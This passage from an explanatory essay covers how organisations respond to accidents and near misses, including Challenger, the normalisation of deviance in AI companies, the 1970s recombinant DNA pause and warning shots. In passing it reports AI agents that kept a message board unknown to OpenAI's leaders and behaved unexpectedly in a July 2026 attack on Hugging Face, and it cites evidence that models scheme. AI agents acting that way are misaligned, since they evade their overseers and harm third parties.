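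Bennett and Snyder also list Haunschild and Sullivan's study among those that used a similar method, but it seems less vulnerable to the problem with running totals than their list suggests. Haunschild and Sullivan counted accidents over three years instead of an airline's whole history, which is close to what Bennett and Snyder recommend. The study's most important finding also concerns the variety of causes, and there is no obvious reason why that problem would make variety appear helpful.

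The list does not include Madsen's study of coal mines. He estimated effects for particular years after an accident, and a permanent running total would not naturally produce a protective effect that disappears after five years. The other two studies on the list are Baum and Dahlin's of railways and Staats and Gino's of heart surgeons. Staats and Gino found that surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures, which is the opposite of the usual result. The statistical problem cannot easily explain this finding, because it pushes estimates in the other direction.

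Bennett and Snyder do not claim to have refuted any of these studies. The original researchers used different controls and adjustments, some of which may have reduced the problem, and the only way to find out is to reanalyse each dataset.

Later research has not settled whether organisations learn more from failures than from successes. *Failure is an option* (2024), a paper about unsuccessful innovation, still cites Madsen and Desai as part of the literature on failure. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) also study rocket launches, in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*. They assume that know-how grows with each launch and fades over time, so their work does not test whether failures add more to it than successes. Psychologists are separately debating how individuals learn from failure. *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent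 Failures to Learn From Failure”* defends experiments in which people learned less from failure than from success, against the criticism that participants were merely giving consistent answers.

### Lower accident rates and changed defaults

A study of accident rates, however good, would not show whether accidents lead organisations to reverse hazardous defaults, because an organisation can have fewer accidents without changing any default. Madsen believes that a death reminds miners to pay more attention to safety procedures they already have. That would explain why the protection fades, since attention declines and people leave. If the mines had replaced dangerous equipment, the benefit should have lasted longer.

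An organisation can also reverse a default without any change in its accident rate. The open port in Fiat Chrysler's vehicles caused no known crash, so a study of accidents would show no improvement after the company had it blocked.

Haunschild and Sullivan came closest to testing whether organisations fix particular hazards. They checked whether an airline that had experienced a certain type of cause went on to have fewer events with that cause. They found a reduction only for accidents with a single cause, which are presumably the easiest to understand and the hardest to blame on something else. But their 23 types of cause were broad, such as pilot error and maintenance, so an airline could have corrected one dangerous setting without noticeably changing the total for its type.

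### Reversals that nobody records

Researchers could instead collect known reversals and count how many followed accidents. This method is prone to selection bias, because reversals that follow accidents are more likely to be recorded. Accidents lead to investigations, lawsuits and news stories, while a company that changes a setting before anyone gets hurt may leave only a line in its release notes.

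Suppose that organisations reverse 100 hazardous defaults. They reverse 30 after accidents, and all 30 enter the public record. They reverse the other 70 quietly beforehand, and only five of those become known:

| | Actual reversals | Recorded reversals |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 30 | 30 |
| Before any accident | 70 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 35 |
| Share after an accident | 30% | 86% |

Organisations usually act before an accident, but anyone who relied on the record would conclude that they almost always wait for one. That conclusion would be wrong even if every entry were accurate, and a larger sample from the same sources would not correct it. If half of the quiet reversals became known, the share of recorded reversals that followed an accident would fall to 30 out of 65, or 46 per cent, which is still well above the true share.

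Fiat Chrysler's improved software for new vehicles was nearly one of these unrecorded changes, but the company later had to give the regulator a chronology that included it.

The bias can also work the other way, because companies may settle claims confidentially or, as Edmondson's research suggests, discourage staff from reporting failures, while advertising improvements that make them look responsible. The record gives the correct share of reversals that followed accidents only if those reversals are as likely to become known as the ones made before an accident.

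The share of reversals that follow accidents also does not show how often an accident leads to a reversal. If another 170 hazardous defaults had caused accidents and nobody had changed them, only 30 of 200 accident-causing defaults, or 15 per cent, would have been reversed, even though 86 per cent of recorded reversals followed an accident. To estimate both figures, researchers would need to list an industry's hazardous defaults before knowing which would cause accidents, and then follow all of them, including those that nobody changes.

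## Why warnings short of an accident are heeded or ignored

Warnings about a hazardous default often come before any accident, as a near miss, a troubling measurement or an engineer's objection. OpenAI's staff had three warnings about their test environments before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Psychologists have found that one reason people ignore such warnings is that a near miss can make them feel safer.

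### Lucky escapes in the laboratory

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, failure or a near miss that owed something to luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed. If an organisation judges its managers this way, a manager who narrowly avoids a disaster will face little pressure to change anything.

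Further experiments tested whether near misses also affect what people do next. Participants planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, using estimates of how badly its wheels might be damaged. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data on failures but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

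This is not always a mistake, because a safe outcome can be evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose someone thinks that a storm has either a 10 or a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover, and considers the two equally likely. Their overall estimate is 25 per cent. If the rover then survives three storms, the lower figure becomes more plausible, and the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. But if they already know that the chance is 25 per cent, the rover's survival should not change their estimate.

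Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not fully account for their results. Participants felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore state the correct probability of failure and still be too relaxed about taking the risk.

People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA article for workplace-safety specialists, describes the other interpretation, that only "dumb luck" prevented the accident. People who hear this version take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. So a frightening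 account of a near miss may stop it from reassuring people without making them more careful than before.

### The near misses that airlines learned from

Airlines have done better than these experiments suggest, though only with some near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used records of 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007 to study whether American airlines could keep improving safety now that accidents were so rare. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), the airlines learned from types of near miss that had previously led to accidents, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They paid less attention to types that had not yet caused an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been still.

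Airlines have to choose which near misses to investigate because the term covers so much. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, as quoted by Georgetown University, includes any occurrence short of an accident that "could have affected" safety. Past accidents are a reasonable guide to which near misses matter most, but relying on them means that a new hazard gets little attention until it has hurt someone. The Lion Air flight that landed safely the day before the first 737 MAX crash was a near miss involving such a hazard.

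The result has another possible explanation. Airlines already had procedures and equipment for dealing with fire and ice, so after a near miss they could apply a known remedy more strictly. An unfamiliar problem would have required them to find a remedy first. The two explanations are hard to separate because the accidents that made a hazard familiar also led people to develop remedies for it.

Airlines and space agencies can't learn from near misses that nobody reports. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Madsen's finding that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders showed that they valued safety and emphasised a project's importance. Reporting was low when the shuttle Columbia made its last flight. Foam debris had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster.

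Madsen advises airlines to look at events that they once considered unacceptable but that have since become common. NASA failed to do this with the space shuttle Challenger.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, the gas eroded one ring, but the joint held.

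Engineers studied the damage and calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint, which also had a second ring as a backup. As more rings came back eroded, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted. NASA kept flying and now tolerated some erosion, although the original standard had allowed none.

Diane Vaughan based the idea of the normalisation of deviance on these decisions. An organisation departs from safe practice, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal. In her account, the engineers and managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly, and each decision followed reasonably from the one before.

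On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because temperatures below freezing were forecast. They feared that the cold would make the boosters' rubber seals work too slowly, and wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* recounts that Allan McDonald, a senior Thiokol engineer, was told that the decision was not his concern. He refused to sign the approval, so his boss signed instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

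The engineers could have made a better case from data they already had. The discussion that night focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and since some of those launches had been warm, temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also looked at flights without damage, and found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had shown damage, while every colder launch had.

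Normalisation explains well why NASA was flying with a joint that did not work as designed. It explains the final decision less completely, because the people who knew the joint best had stopped accepting the risk. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, emphasise that the burden of proof had reversed. Engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop it had to show that it was unsafe, which is hard to do for conditions in which nobody has flown.

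### Whether AI companies are drifting the same way

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI are prone to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms in the research on organisational failure and illustrate them with Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the 737 MAX:

| Mechanism | Historical example | Claim about AI companies |
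|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a delay |
| False assurance | Eroded O-rings had not yet caused a disaster | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as proof of safety |
| Blocked information | Reactor operators handled faults informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
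| Weak oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety rules |

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The claim of weak oversight is the easiest to support, because companies' safety policies are public and anyone can see who wrote them. As evidence that information is blocked, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and publicly complained that their companies put products first. Those researchers may be right, but others who thought their concerns had been heard had less reason to leave or speak out.

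The Hugging Face attack is a better example of blocked information than of false assurance, because the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the agents' message board. Barkett and colleagues mention the attack in their discussion of false assurance.

The term is also difficult to apply to such a new industry. NASA had a standard for its O-rings, so Vaughan could show when the agency departed from it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature standards and that current practice becomes the baseline. It is therefore often unclear what a company is deviating from. The term is easier to apply when a company has made a specific commitment, such as a rule that every test must have a working monitor, and then begins to tolerate exceptions.

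All three historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. But they also conclude that AI companies are predisposed to drift towards failure, which is partly a claim about how likely failure is.

Some invented numbers show why the cases cannot support that claim. Out of 1,000 organisations, ten have a disaster, and all ten have the four mechanisms. If 90 of the other 990 also have them, 10 per cent of organisations with the mechanisms have a disaster, and none of those without them do. But if 790 of the 990 have them, the rate among organisations with the mechanisms is only 1.25 per cent, barely above the overall average of 1 per cent. Someone who studied three of the disasters would see the same thing in both situations.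 The discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch had a similar flaw, because it left out the flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation and rail. This suggests that the problem is not limited to a few badly run organisations. The mechanisms are also less useful for predicting disasters, since they evidently exist in industries where disasters are rare. To find out how dangerous they are, researchers would need to compare organisations that had disasters with similar ones that did not.

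The cases support the more modest conclusion that competent people who follow their organisation's procedures can still approve something disastrous, so a completed safety review is not proof of safety. The cases also give AI companies specific things to check, such as whether anyone who objects to a release gets a written answer. Barkett and colleagues recommend such answers, safety teams that managers under pressure to release a product cannot overrule, and an independent investigator modelled on the NTSB. The investigator would reduce secrecy but, as with Tesla, would not force a company to act.

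### Hazards that people already knew about

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on many of the same disasters but puts less weight on gradual drift. It argues that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common measure of how accurately a model classifies.)

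In one of their examples, the default was wrong from the start. An American healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. A company watching only for drift in its standards would have missed the problem.

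Kroll and colleagues also argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and incentives. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, so a model that does well in tests may still be unsafe in use. They would rather remove a hazard from the design, as changing a default does, than add controls to contain it, such as warnings.

Their claim that the hazards were well known needs some qualification. They also write that designers who foresaw a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Both can be true if the people who knew of the hazard could not change the design, as at Thiokol. But hindsight makes the important warnings easy to pick out. A large engineering project produces many warnings, and accident reports seldom mention those that people acted on or that turned out not to matter.

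The two papers differ most over the risks of advanced AI. Barkett and colleagues see organisational failure as an additional danger, however capable AI systems become, and cite evidence that models can scheme. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and think that concern about hypothetical future systems distracts from real ones. The Hugging Face attack fits poorly with a strict version of their view. As they would expect, organisational failings made it possible, but it also depended on the agents' own unexpected behaviour.

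### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists in the 1970s acted on a warning before anyone had been hurt. They had learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

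By 1973 the technique had become much easier, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

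The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines that scientists had to follow if they wanted NIH money. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

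The rules became looser as evidence accumulated. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Researchers also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

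The biologists had in effect adopted a fail-safe default. They stopped the experiments that worried them, allowed them again under strict conditions, and relaxed the conditions once they had evidence. Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the alarm had been excessive. The guidelines delayed research, and nobody can say whether they prevented an accident. But the biologists could not have known in 1974 that the risk was small, and the later tests allowed NIH to relax the rules with some confidence.

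Conditions in 1974 made a pause unusually easy. Few laboratories could do the experiments, leaders in the field raised the alarm, and one agency funded much of the work. Hardly any biotechnology industry existed to object. The pause also covered only certain experiments, so most biologists could carry on working. AI companies, which compete with each other, would have much more to lose from a pause.

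### Warning shots

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a "warning shot". They think a serious but limited disaster would persuade governments to restrict AI research after years of abstract arguments had failed.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replies that an event persuades only people who are prepared to see it as a warning. Others will call it a technical fault, a case of misuse or an unlucky accident. OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June fits her argument. The argument would be hard to disprove if the only sign that people were prepared was that the event later persuaded them. It is more useful if people say in advance which events should count as warnings and how they will respond.

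Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone, doubt that a useful warning would come first. They think an AI able to kill everyone would be unlikely to make a clumsy attempt beforehand and give people time to respond. A weaker system might cause a disaster, but governments could respond badly or conclude that more advanced systems would be safer. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, waiting for a warning shot is dangerous even for people who are ready to recognise one.

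History offers a partial test of whether such events change policy. The Option Space, an online newsletter, has reviewed well-known crises to see which led to international agreements. It identifies five conditions that seem to help: an institution with the right expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, favourable politics and an available solution. Three of its cases compare as follows:

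| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | IAEA | UN Environment Programme |
| Harm across borders | None | Radioactive fallout across Europe | A threat to many countries |
| Politics | Little reason for countries to cooperate | Foreign pressure and a more open Soviet government | American support for a strong treaty |
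| Solution | Changes to American rules | Conventions that the IAEA could draft quickly | Substitutes for the chemicals responsible |
| International result | Voluntary safety reviews | Two binding conventions within five months | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

A disaster's severity alone does not explain these results. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. That may be partly because the Chernobyl conventions already existed. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025.

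The ozone case shows how much preparation mattered. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time the hole appeared, diplomats had a forum for negotiations and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit. The case fits the condition of a clear cause less well, because scientists were still working out whether the chemicals had caused the hole when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

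This review is better suited to its question than Barkett and colleagues' study of three disasters, because it includes events that did not lead to agreements. But it covers few cases, and it looks for the conditions in the same cases that suggested them. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, so a handful of cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. Many of the cases are also already cited in debates about AI, so the review may leave out crises that were forgotten because nothing came of them.

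Treaties are also a high bar for success. Three Mile Island produced none, but it led to better operator training, reforms at the American nuclear regulator and a new industry body that inspected plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, that body became the model for an international one. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the review counts as a possible early warning shot, likewise led to new government AI safety institutes but no binding international agreement.

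The history supports Elmore's point that preparation matters, though it suggests that institutions and workable remedies matter as well as people's beliefs. It cannot settle Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, because every crisis in the review left people able to respond. Anyone who shares their doubt has a reason to stop the most worrying work before an accident happens, as the biologists did in 1974.
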